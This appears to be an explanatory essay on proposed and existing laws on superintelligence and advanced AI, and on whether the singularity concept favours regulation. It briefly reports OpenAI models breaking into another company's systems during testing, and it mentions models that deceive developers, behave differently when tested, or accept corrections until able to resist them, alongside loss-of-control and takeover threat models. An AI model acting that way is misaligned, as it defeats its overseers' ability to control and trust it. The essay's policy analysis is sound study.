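Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want an outright ban on superintelligence. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined it in early September 2026 as AI able to "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, they defined it as an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". The change matters because matching people across a broad range of tasks is roughly AGI, and today's leading models may already do it. Neither definition specifies whether "human" means a typical person or the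 best expert.

Both versions have an alternative test, which an AI meets if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the American government. This test doesn't compare the AI with human minds, so it could apply to an AI of modest general ability that was extremely good at designing viruses.

The bill would also prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Other advanced AI development would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison for violations, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", according to the press release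 in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The department would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.

Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence had no number when its sponsors unveiled it, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) gave it little chance of passing. It has not become law, and its sponsors would have to introduce it again in the new Congress. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements against superintelligence, which no treaty yet bans.

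A similar British proposal has not reached Parliament. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) argues for banning the pursuit of superintelligence, with the AI Security Institute as a possible regulator. The article equates superintelligence with "smarter-than-human AI", but also describes the companies' aim as AI that can outcompete people at most cognitive and economically valuable tasks. A court would need to know which description was the legal test.

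### Laws already in force

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Running 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 116 days. Like the other rules lawmakers have passed for advanced AI, SB 53 is not based on superintelligence. Hibbard's 2003 draft limited how fast a machine could run rather than the total operations used in training.

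SB 53 requires disclosure and does not forbid any level of ability. Developers with revenue above $500 million a year must publish their plans for managing "catastrophic risk", meaning the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a model evading the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report certain accidents to the state, including a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

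The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine the makers of such models for breaking the Act. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how companies can comply. Companies that don't sign it must show in some other way that they comply.

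Loss of control is one of four risks that signatories of the code must always assess. The code defines it as people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" and lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, and AI that improves other AI by itself. A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The code therefore comes closer than SB 53 to restricting the events that proponents of the singularity describe, but the company is the first to judge its own model.

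Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a more direct remedy for loss of control in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems. Their AI Kill Switch Act would give the federal government clear authority to shut down "rogue AI models", according to *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue* (2026), from Lieu's office. The bill has not become law.

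### Burnham's tipping point

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that humans must remain in control of AI. He warned of a tipping point at which AI could improve itself "without human direction", in ways people might not understand or be able to control, according to the Prime Minister's Office announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

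Burnham relied on a letter from the AI Security Institute, which was much less certain. In the transcript published in Byrne (2026), *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, he quotes the institute as finding evidence that AI is speeding up AI development. But the institute called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go and whether AI could ever build more capable AI with no human involved. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

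Burnham proposed four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the companies.
- Developers build AI for good uses, such as medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

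These principles are not binding. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, to adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" at its summit that November. The United States is a member, and Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. The Prime Minister's Office announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, but no law to enforce the principles in Britain.

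Burnham's tipping point matches the self-improvement meaning of the singularity but not Vinge's core definition, because an AI could take over the work of improving AI while remaining worse than people at most other things. It also would not necessarily lead to an intelligence explosion, because AI might improve itself only slowly.

The announcement treats human involvement and human control as nearly the same, though a company could leave all its research to AI and still be able to inspect the results and stop the machines. Such a company would meet the institute's test for recursive self-improvement but might still comply with Burnham's first principle. Casar's approach is stricter. He wants to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", whether or not people could intervene.

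### An AI that outperforms mathematicians but cannot run a business

Suppose a company with revenue of $2 billion trains a general language model using 3 × 10^26 operations. The model outperforms every living mathematician, but it cannot run a business and does worse than a typical person at most other mental work. The table shows how each law or proposal would apply to it.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Result |
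|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Petition | Not superintelligence, because running a business is a cognitive task |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | In committee | Not superintelligence, but the company must have it tested before deployment |
| Sanders and Casar's early wording | Replaced | Possibly superintelligence, because mathematics contains a broad range of tasks |
| Sanders and Casar's later wording | Proposed | Not superintelligence unless it could disempower humanity, but prohibited if it has a precursor characteristic |
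| California's SB 53 | In force | Legal, with disclosure duties |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Act in force, code voluntary | Legal if the company meets its duties, including assessing loss of control |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | Legal until it goes rogue |
| Burnham's principles | Not binding | Acceptable if people can direct it and step in |

The two laws in force apply to this model because of its size and generality, not its mathematical skill. If the company had used only 5 × 10^24 operations, the model would fall below both thresholds, although the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. A system that could do only mathematics might escape both laws at any size, because they cover only models that can do a wide range of tasks.

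Mathematical skill could still make the model dangerous. Much of modern encryption depends on problems that mathematicians believe are hard, and a model that solved them might be able to read bank records or military messages. Whether this amounts to a capacity to "disempower humanity" would depend on what else the model could do. It would not count as superintelligent under any of the definitions based on general intelligence, although someone using Vinge's 1993 wording could say that it had brought about the singularity.

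### Whether superintelligence is too vague to regulate

Critics of a ban object that nobody can say where superintelligence begins. Under Sanders and Casar's definition, for example, whether a system exceeds people in "most" domains depends on how a regulator counts them. The model above would qualify if the regulator's list had twenty branches of mathematics and one entry each for business, law, medicine and teaching, but if mathematics were a single entry, the model would exceed people in only one domain out of five.

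American courts can strike down a criminal law for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. A developer may also be unable to tell in advance whether a model will be illegal, because many of its abilities become apparent only in tests after training. Even then, the results may depend on how the test is set up, as GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 did.

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies that laws routinely regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that by the time anyone can prove a system is superintelligent, it may be too late to act, according to Resistbot's petition for the bill, *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Courts, for example, decide what counts as negligence without a numerical test. But his reply supports licensing more than it supports a criminal ban with no agency to interpret it, because a company that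 needs a licence can find out how the regulator interprets the law before it builds anything. Sanders and Casar's bill would create such an agency.

Legislators can also avoid the vague term by regulating something measurable that tends to accompany the danger. Drink-driving laws, for example, limit alcohol in the blood because police cannot easily measure how badly someone will drive. Some drivers above the limit would get home safely, and an exhausted driver who has drunk nothing may crash, but the limit is still useful because decades of crash data connect alcohol with accidents. Nobody has comparable data connecting the size of a training run with loss of control, so the thresholds for AI are closer to guesses.

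### What each proxy misses

**Computing power.** A computing threshold is easy to apply before training begins, since a developer has to plan how many chips to use and for how long. But it becomes less strict as methods improve. Suppose the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. Training a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.1 × 10^25 in two years, well below California's threshold, and 3.7 × 10^24 in three, below Europe's as well. Regulators could lower the thresholds, but each reduction would cover more developers. A count of training operations also doesn't measure the improvement a company can get after training by letting a model work on a problem for longer or by running thousands of copies together.

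**Data centres.** Sanders also introduced a bill in March 2026 that would stop construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Data centres are hard to hide, so the ban would be simple to enforce. It would do little about a software breakthrough that ran in existing data centres, and it would also delay new ones meant for harmless work. The bill went to committee and has not become law.

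California's $500 million revenue test spares small firms the cost of the law's heaviest duties. It also exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors but has nothing to sell, even if its only project is superintelligence.

**Injury and damage** are easier to establish than intelligence, but a rule that depends on them may not cover an incident that hurts nobody but is still a warning. No deaths or injuries were reported when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the incident would probably not have counted as a loss of control under SB 53's reporting rule. A separate clause does cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer. A limit based on single incidents also leaves out harm that builds up slowly, such as people handing decisions to machines until they cannot take them back.

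**Dangerous abilities.** Tests for particular abilities come closer to measuring what people fear, and they would apply to narrow systems as well as general ones. But the results depend on how hard the testers try, and a model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Broad wording, meanwhile, can cover too much. Today's chatbots can already write convincing lies, so a literal reading of a ban on AI with the capacity to deceive humans would cover products now on sale. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI, so the new department would have to read the phrase more narrowly.

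A rule against loss of control covers a dangerous machine whether or not it is more intelligent than people. But it does not protect against an owner who uses a perfectly obedient machine to seize power, which was Hibbard's worry. Control is also hard to measure in advance, because a system may accept every correction until it can resist one.

**Human involvement.** Burnham's tipping point suggests measuring how much of AI research people still do. Anthropic's index of how much of its research Claude does is an early attempt at this. A legal limit based on this measure would be easy to evade. A company could employ one person to approve every decision the machines made, and the work would still count as involving a human, even if that person understood none of it.

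## Whether the concept is neutral about regulation

Laws on advanced AI do not mention the singularity, but people who argue about those laws often do, and they draw opposite conclusions from it. Hibbard treated the prospect of a singularity as a reason for strict rules, as Yudkowsky now does. Vinge and Kurzweil treated it as a reason to expect strict rules to fail or do harm. One side may have seen an implication of the concept that the other missed, or both may have added their own beliefs to a concept that is itself neutral.

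A concept can influence people's views on a policy even if it logically implies nothing about that policy. For example, opponents of the American estate tax call it the "death tax". Both names refer to the same tax, so neither implies that the tax is wrong, but people may like a "death tax" less. Similarly, accepting the concept of a singularity might not commit anyone to a view about regulation, but constant talk of one might still lead voters and officials to prefer some rules over others.

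### What a definition leaves open

By Vinge's 1993 definition, the singularity happens when technology creates entities with greater-than-human intelligence. Someone who accepts that definition still needs three kinds of belief before taking a position on any particular rule:

- Likelihood. Will the event happen, and how soon?
- Value. How good or bad would the results be, and how much danger is worth accepting for the benefits?
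- Effect. What would the rule change, given that some developers might ignore it?

Seismologists can define a magnitude 9 earthquake exactly, but a city can't decide how strong its buildings must be from that definition alone. It also needs to know how often such earthquakes strike there, how much harm a collapse would do, and whether builders would obey the code.

People who think the singularity calls for regulation also believe that it could cause irreversible harm and that rules would reduce the danger. Either belief could be false even if a singularity happened. Vinge's opposing view of bans depends on a belief about competition. Someone who accepts his definition but thinks a few governments could police the world's supply of chips has no reason to share that view.

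Some of the other meanings look less neutral. For instance, anyone who believes that technology follows smooth curves must doubt that a law could change the date of the singularity much. That doubt is a prediction about what laws can achieve, and including it in a definition would not make it true. If a worldwide ban held for fifty years, the predicted curve would turn out to be wrong.

If nothing about life after the singularity can be predicted, nobody can claim that a rule would make it better or worse. Only a rule that prevented the singularity would have a foreseeable result, because people would keep the world they know. Whether that is desirable depends on how much they like that world. A healthy person might prefer it to a complete unknown, while someone dying of an incurable disease might not.

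### Two people who disagree about a rule

People can agree about the singularity and still disagree about regulation. Anna and Ben, for example, might both think there is a 50 per cent chance of a singularity and a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe if it happens. They would then both put the risk of a catastrophic singularity at 10 per cent.

A government proposes a safety rule. Anna thinks it would cut the 20 per cent to 10 per cent, which would lower the total risk by 5 percentage points. Ben thinks careful developers would obey the rule and lose their lead to careless ones. He expects the 20 per cent to rise to 25 per cent, which would add 2.5 percentage points to the total risk.

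| Chance of a singularity | Risk without the rule | Risk with the rule, if Anna is right | Risk with the rule, if Ben is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 2% | 1% | 2.5% |

In the lower row, both are more sceptical about the singularity. The amounts at stake are smaller, but Anna still thinks the rule helps and Ben still thinks it does harm. Convincing Ben that the singularity is more likely would make him oppose the rule more strongly.

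If the rule has other drawbacks, whether someone supports it can still depend on how likely a singularity is. Suppose Anna considers those drawbacks as bad as 2 points of extra risk. She would support the rule at a 50 per cent chance of a singularity, when it removes 5 points of risk, and oppose it at a 10 per cent chance, when it removes only 1. A third person who is unsure whether Anna is right and cares only about the risk should support the rule if the chance that she is right is more than one in three.

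Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, object to choosing policies by this kind of calculation. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that a sound probability needs either a record of similar events, such as car insurers have, or a precise model, such as poker players have. Neither exists for an AI catastrophe, so estimates of the risk are personal judgements that can differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason not to base a law on Anna's or Ben's figures. But even without any figures, Anna and Ben could still disagree about whether the rule would make a catastrophe more likely.

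### Definitions that include a loss of control

The neutral reading is hardest to defend when the singularity is defined as AI outpacing human control, because that definition seems to include a bad outcome. The definition also implies that rules can work only before the singularity, because afterward nobody could enforce them on the machines.

Even this is true only if the loss of control is permanent. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, people briefly lost control of a market run largely by machines. American share prices plunged and largely recovered within an hour, and automated trading probably played a part. Regulators responded with new limits, such as circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor give this as an example of how governments can regulate dangerous uses of AI as they arise.

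Even if the definition specifies a permanent loss of control, it doesn't follow that governments should act beforehand. A vaccine works only before an infection, but that doesn't show that a particular vaccine is safe or effective. A rule made in time could fail, move research to a country with weaker safeguards, or block medicines that would have saved more lives than the rule did. Some people might not want to prevent the loss of control if they expected machines to govern better than humans.

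Other writers doubt that the loss would be permanent, because people would have many chances to step in. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects several versions of this argument. The psychologist Steven Pinker responded to the worry about a malevolent, all-powerful computer by advising people not to build one. Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, suggested in 2016 that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. The AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors argued that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep people alive until machines ran the whole economy, because it would need them to supply electricity and chips.

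Swoboda and colleagues agree that people can decide not to build a superintelligence, but they have little faith in later chances to intervene. They think a superintelligence would probably find ways to get resources without human help, because by definition it would be far better than people at planning and persuasion. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

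The definition does not establish how much power superior intelligence would bring. That depends on what the machine is connected to and how people have prepared. A mind could be more persuasive than any human and still fail to persuade a guard who has orders not to listen to it. It is reasonable to rely more on early rules than on late ones, but this is based on a judgement about what such a machine could do in practice, not on the definition.

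### Ted Chu's case for a concept with values

Ted Chu, a former chief economist of General Motors, thinks the concept should not be neutral. In a 2014 post for Singularity Weblog, he complained that the singularity as popularly defined is merely technological and gives people no positive purpose. He said it also frightens them by suggesting a future they can't understand or take part in. He wrote that science is not value-free and that the concept of the singularity shouldn't be either. He wanted its supporters to present a posthuman future as highly desirable and to make achieving it their mission.

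Chu's complaint supports the view that the current concept is neutral, since he would not need to add values to a concept that already had them. His proposal would not settle the disagreement, because redefining the word would provide no new evidence about the event. If "singularity" came to mean a desirable posthuman future, people who now ask whether the singularity would be good would instead have to ask whether what AI companies are building is a singularity.

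Chu drew no conclusion about regulation, and his mission does not imply one. Someone who shared it might want developers to move quickly. But someone who thought the posthuman future was the most important project in history might want very strict rules, because a badly made machine could ruin it for ever. Yudkowsky had a similar mix of high hopes and great caution when he turned to designing friendly AI.

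### Jones's model of growth and extinction

People who agree about the risks and about what a rule would achieve may still disagree about how much danger is worth accepting. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) used simple models of economic growth to show how large this disagreement can be.

In Jones's basic model, each year of using AI makes people about 10 per cent richer but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction. He values a year of an American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year. Another year of AI is worth having until this ratio reaches ten, the point at which the risk of extinction begins to outweigh the gain in consumption. The ratio rises as people get richer, because extra goods matter less to them and staying alive to enjoy what they have matters more.

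How fast the ratio rises depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If risk aversion is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would be 55 times richer if they survived, but would have run a one-in-three risk of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a 4 per cent risk. If the danger is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, they should stop when the ratio reaches five. Americans have already passed that point, so they should never start.

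Jones then considers a singularity in an economist's sense, in which consumption becomes infinite at once. People face a single gamble, which ends either in extinction or in unlimited wealth. When risk aversion is 2, his assumptions imply that a year's well-being is

*u* = 7 − 1/*c*

where *c* is consumption and today's American average is 1. Well-being today is therefore 6, and infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year would slowly deliver much of that gain anyway. Jones adds up well-being over the whole future, counting each year about 2 per cent less than the one before. The total comes to 325 without AI and 350 after a singularity. The gamble is worth taking if the chance of survival multiplied by 350 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 7.1 per cent.

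The table gives the highest acceptable risk for different degrees of risk aversion. It also shows how this risk changes if AI also halves the death rate from 1 per cent a year to 0.5 per cent, which would double life expectancy to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | Singularity with no change in the death rate | Singularity that halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 7.1% | 30% |
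| 3 | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing, and economists commonly use values above 1. In the other rows, infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, but longer lives justify a large one, because additional years of life lose value more slowly than additional goods do.

Giving more weight to the distant future can either raise or lower the acceptable risk. When Jones gives later years much more weight, the acceptable risk at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent if AI does not extend lives, because there is more to lose. If AI does extend lives, it rises from 30 to 91 per cent. Part of that rise comes from his assumption that birth rates stay the same, so longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, he finds that doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a risk of up to 50 per cent.

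Given these results, Anna and Ben could still disagree about the singularity even if they settled their argument about the safety rule. Suppose the catastrophe they fear is extinction, its chance after a singularity is 20 per cent, and both have a risk aversion of 2. If Anna expects only greater wealth, her limit is 7.1 per cent and she should want to prevent the singularity. Ben should want it to go ahead if he expects the death rate to halve as well, because that raises his limit to 30 per cent.

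Jones points out that his model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until the risk is lower. It also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and counting it as worse would lower all the limits. The model also does not cover whether a government could stop AI if it wanted to.

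The same values of life suggest that a rule could be worth a great deal if it worked. Jones cites a value of about $10 million for the life of a typical 40-year-old American. At that rate, reducing the risk of death by one percentage point is worth $100,000 a person, or two and a half years of consumption. Jones examines how much society should spend on reducing the danger in a later paper, which he lists in the slides for his talk *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2025).

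### Whether talk of superintelligence serves AI companies

Critics of how people use the concept care more about who benefits from it than about what it implies. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema magazine, December 2025), James O'Sullivan argues that warnings about superintelligence increase the power of the companies building it. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks these warnings let executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, who need huge investments and little regulation. He thinks talk of inevitability has a similar effect, because people who believe superintelligence is coming anyway stop asking whether anyone should build it.

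He also argues that the talk draws attention away from people whom AI already harms. His examples include Amazon warehouse workers whose handheld devices time their movements, and poorly paid content moderators who look at images of child abuse so that AI systems can learn to filter out such images. He notes that President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination but reserved its strongest requirements for the most powerful models.

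O'Sullivan complains that talk of superintelligence helped companies avoid regulation, but also that it led Biden to regulate their most powerful models. These complaints seem at odds, though they could both be true if companies find rules about future dangers cheaper to obey than rules about how they treat workers now. But O'Sullivan mainly shows that executives benefit from the talk. Many industries have resisted regulation without predicting a global catastrophe, so AI companies might have resisted it just as well without talk of superintelligence.

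He observed that since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers had been promising human-level AI within a couple of decades and had kept postponing the date. That argument has also weakened in the year since he wrote, because AI now probably matches a typical person at most mental work.

O'Sullivan still wants governments to act. He suggests that developers might have to show that a system is safe before deploying it, and that international agreements could limit the most dangerous research. Tegmark wants similar measures because he fears superintelligence, while O'Sullivan wants the public, rather than a few companies, to decide how AI develops.

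Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the research institute DAIR, and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher criticism. Their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* uses the acronym for seven overlapping movements that they think inspired the race to build AGI, including transhumanism, singularitarianism and longtermism. They trace the values behind the race to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics, and argue that the people trying to build AGI use the language of safety to escape accountability.

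Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It is a poor guide to views on regulation. Kurzweil and Yudkowsky have both spent decades in these movements, but Kurzweil declined to sign a call for a six-month pause, while Yudkowsky wants a worldwide halt. An idea's origins don't show whether it is true, though they can be a reason to check who has had a say in the rules based on it.

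People can use scepticism for political ends too. In the 1950s, tobacco companies began paying to spread doubt about the link between smoking and cancer, because unsettled science was a reason to delay regulation. Fossil fuel companies later did the same with global warming. An AI company that wanted to avoid rules could insist that superintelligence is science fiction, or it could express deep concern to seem responsible enough to regulate itself. Since the same motive could lead a company to either position, its motives are poor evidence about whether superintelligence is near.

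Doubt would also be harder to settle than it was with tobacco. Doctors and statisticians outside the tobacco industry could study the effects of smoking. But many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies that sell it, and nobody can study the effects of a superintelligence before one exists. These companies also employ many of the experts who warn about the danger, so governments have difficulty finding independent advice on either side.

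### Whether expecting superintelligence leads to drastic measures

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology, meaning one like electricity, which changes society greatly but over decades and under human control. They think that superintelligence, as usually conceived, is an incoherent idea, and that such terms are harmful partly because they hide assumptions. An official who asks how to prepare for superintelligence, for example, has already assumed that the term makes sense and that superintelligence is coming.

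Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who expect superintelligence will find nonproliferation appealing, and may think it necessary. Nonproliferation means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences, export controls, or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. If only a few organisations have the technology, governments can watch them. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to withstand attacks and accidents, whatever the cause. For example, they want hospitals to use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their computers and, like Ball, they favour screening DNA orders.

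The two policies can conflict. Open-weight models would give more people tools to defend themselves, but would make a superintelligence harder to contain. Strict licensing might help contain one, but it would leave a few firms in control of AI, and a flaw in one widely used model could then affect everyone who relied on it. A government that restricts AI because it expects superintelligence will therefore have made society less safe if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

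*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up essay by Narayanan and Kapoor from the Knight First Amendment Institute, lists three features that make a government's action "extraordinary": it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, it burdens people other than those who would do the harm, and it bypasses the normal lawmaking process, for example through an emergency order. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. It later lifted most of the restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

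They think politicians like drastic measures because these are easier to carry out than resilience, which requires legislatures to pass laws, agencies to cooperate and thousands of hospitals and schools to improve their defences. In their view, the American government is bad at organising such work, while a president can restrict a few companies with a signature. If this account is right, officials might choose restrictions even if nobody had ever heard of a singularity.

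Someone who expects superintelligence has reason to support nonproliferation only if they also think that it would be dangerous and that governments could limit its spread. Goertzel, for example, expects superintelligence soon but wants many independent groups to build it. Some measures make sense whether or not one expects a singularity. Narayanan and Kapoor support developer transparency, accident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would also help someone who feared a singularity.

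Their account of how early warnings would work is less convincing. They argue that a machine that took its instructions too literally would fail at minor tasks long before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that its makers would then shut it down and redesign it. But the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so a system can do harm outside its maker's computers before anyone trusts it.

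All four combinations of belief and policy have supporters. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence and wants strict limits, while Goertzel expects it and opposes them. O'Sullivan dismisses predictions of superintelligence but wants proof of safety before deployment, while Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea and oppose most restrictions on who may build AI. These cases refute the claim that the concept always leads to one position. They don't show how often it leads to each position, because these writers aren't a random sample.

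### Evidence from experiments and polls

Researchers can test the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. The first had 3,000 participants in the United States, the second had 1,500 there and 1,500 in Britain, and the third had 4,800 in the United States.

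Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group read five news headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read about AI's immediate problems, a third read about its benefits, and the control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, or how much they would matter. They gave all three ratings only in the final experiment.

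Reading about existential threats made people rate AI as more capable of causing them, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. It did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The second experiment contained a possible exception. People who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three experiments. With that many tests and the usual 5 per cent threshold, they could expect about three false positives if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for this, the drop just missed the threshold, with a *P* value of 0.051. In the larger third experiment, the rating rose slightly instead,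 by an amount that chance could easily explain, so the earlier drop was probably a fluke.

These experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses. But they measured opinions soon after a single reading, and years of such headlines might have a different effect. They also don't show what officials and funders do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, cites the results as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open whether existential fears affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), is among those who think fears of superintelligence have overshadowed other dangers.

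The record of legislation gives critics only limited support. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest models. They also point out that attention is not always fixed, so concern about one danger can increase interest in others. In 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a milder law on catastrophic risk, so California has now legislated on both. Nobody can tell what it would have done about present harms if fewer people had been talking about extinction.

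Talk of extinction may also be a poor way to win support for regulation. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that it has not led to sustained public action. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't connect extinction with their own lives. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. They studied how to mobilise the public, so the results don't show which rules people would support.

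Polls measure views on regulation more directly. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults. Of these, 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either at all or until it was proven safe and controllable, and 73 per cent wanted strong regulation of advanced AI. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development without regulation. The institute wants a ban and chose the questions, so different wording might have produced smaller majorities.

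At least 37 per cent of respondents must have given both of the popular answers, because 64 and 73 per cent add up to 137. This overlap doesn't mean the thought of superhuman AI made them want regulation. People who already distrust technology companies might support any restriction a pollster suggests, and others might want regulation because of deepfakes. The pollsters also asked what people wanted, which is different from whether they expected superhuman AI to arrive.

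A correlation between expecting a singularity and wanting regulation would not show that either belief affects the other, because fear of AI could lead someone to hold both. An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could give one group only a definition of the singularity, a second group the definition and a forecast that it will happen soon, and a third group the definition, the forecast and a warning of disaster. They could then ask all three groups, and a control group that had read nothing, about the same set of rules. If the concept were neutral in use, the group that read only the definition would answer like the control group.
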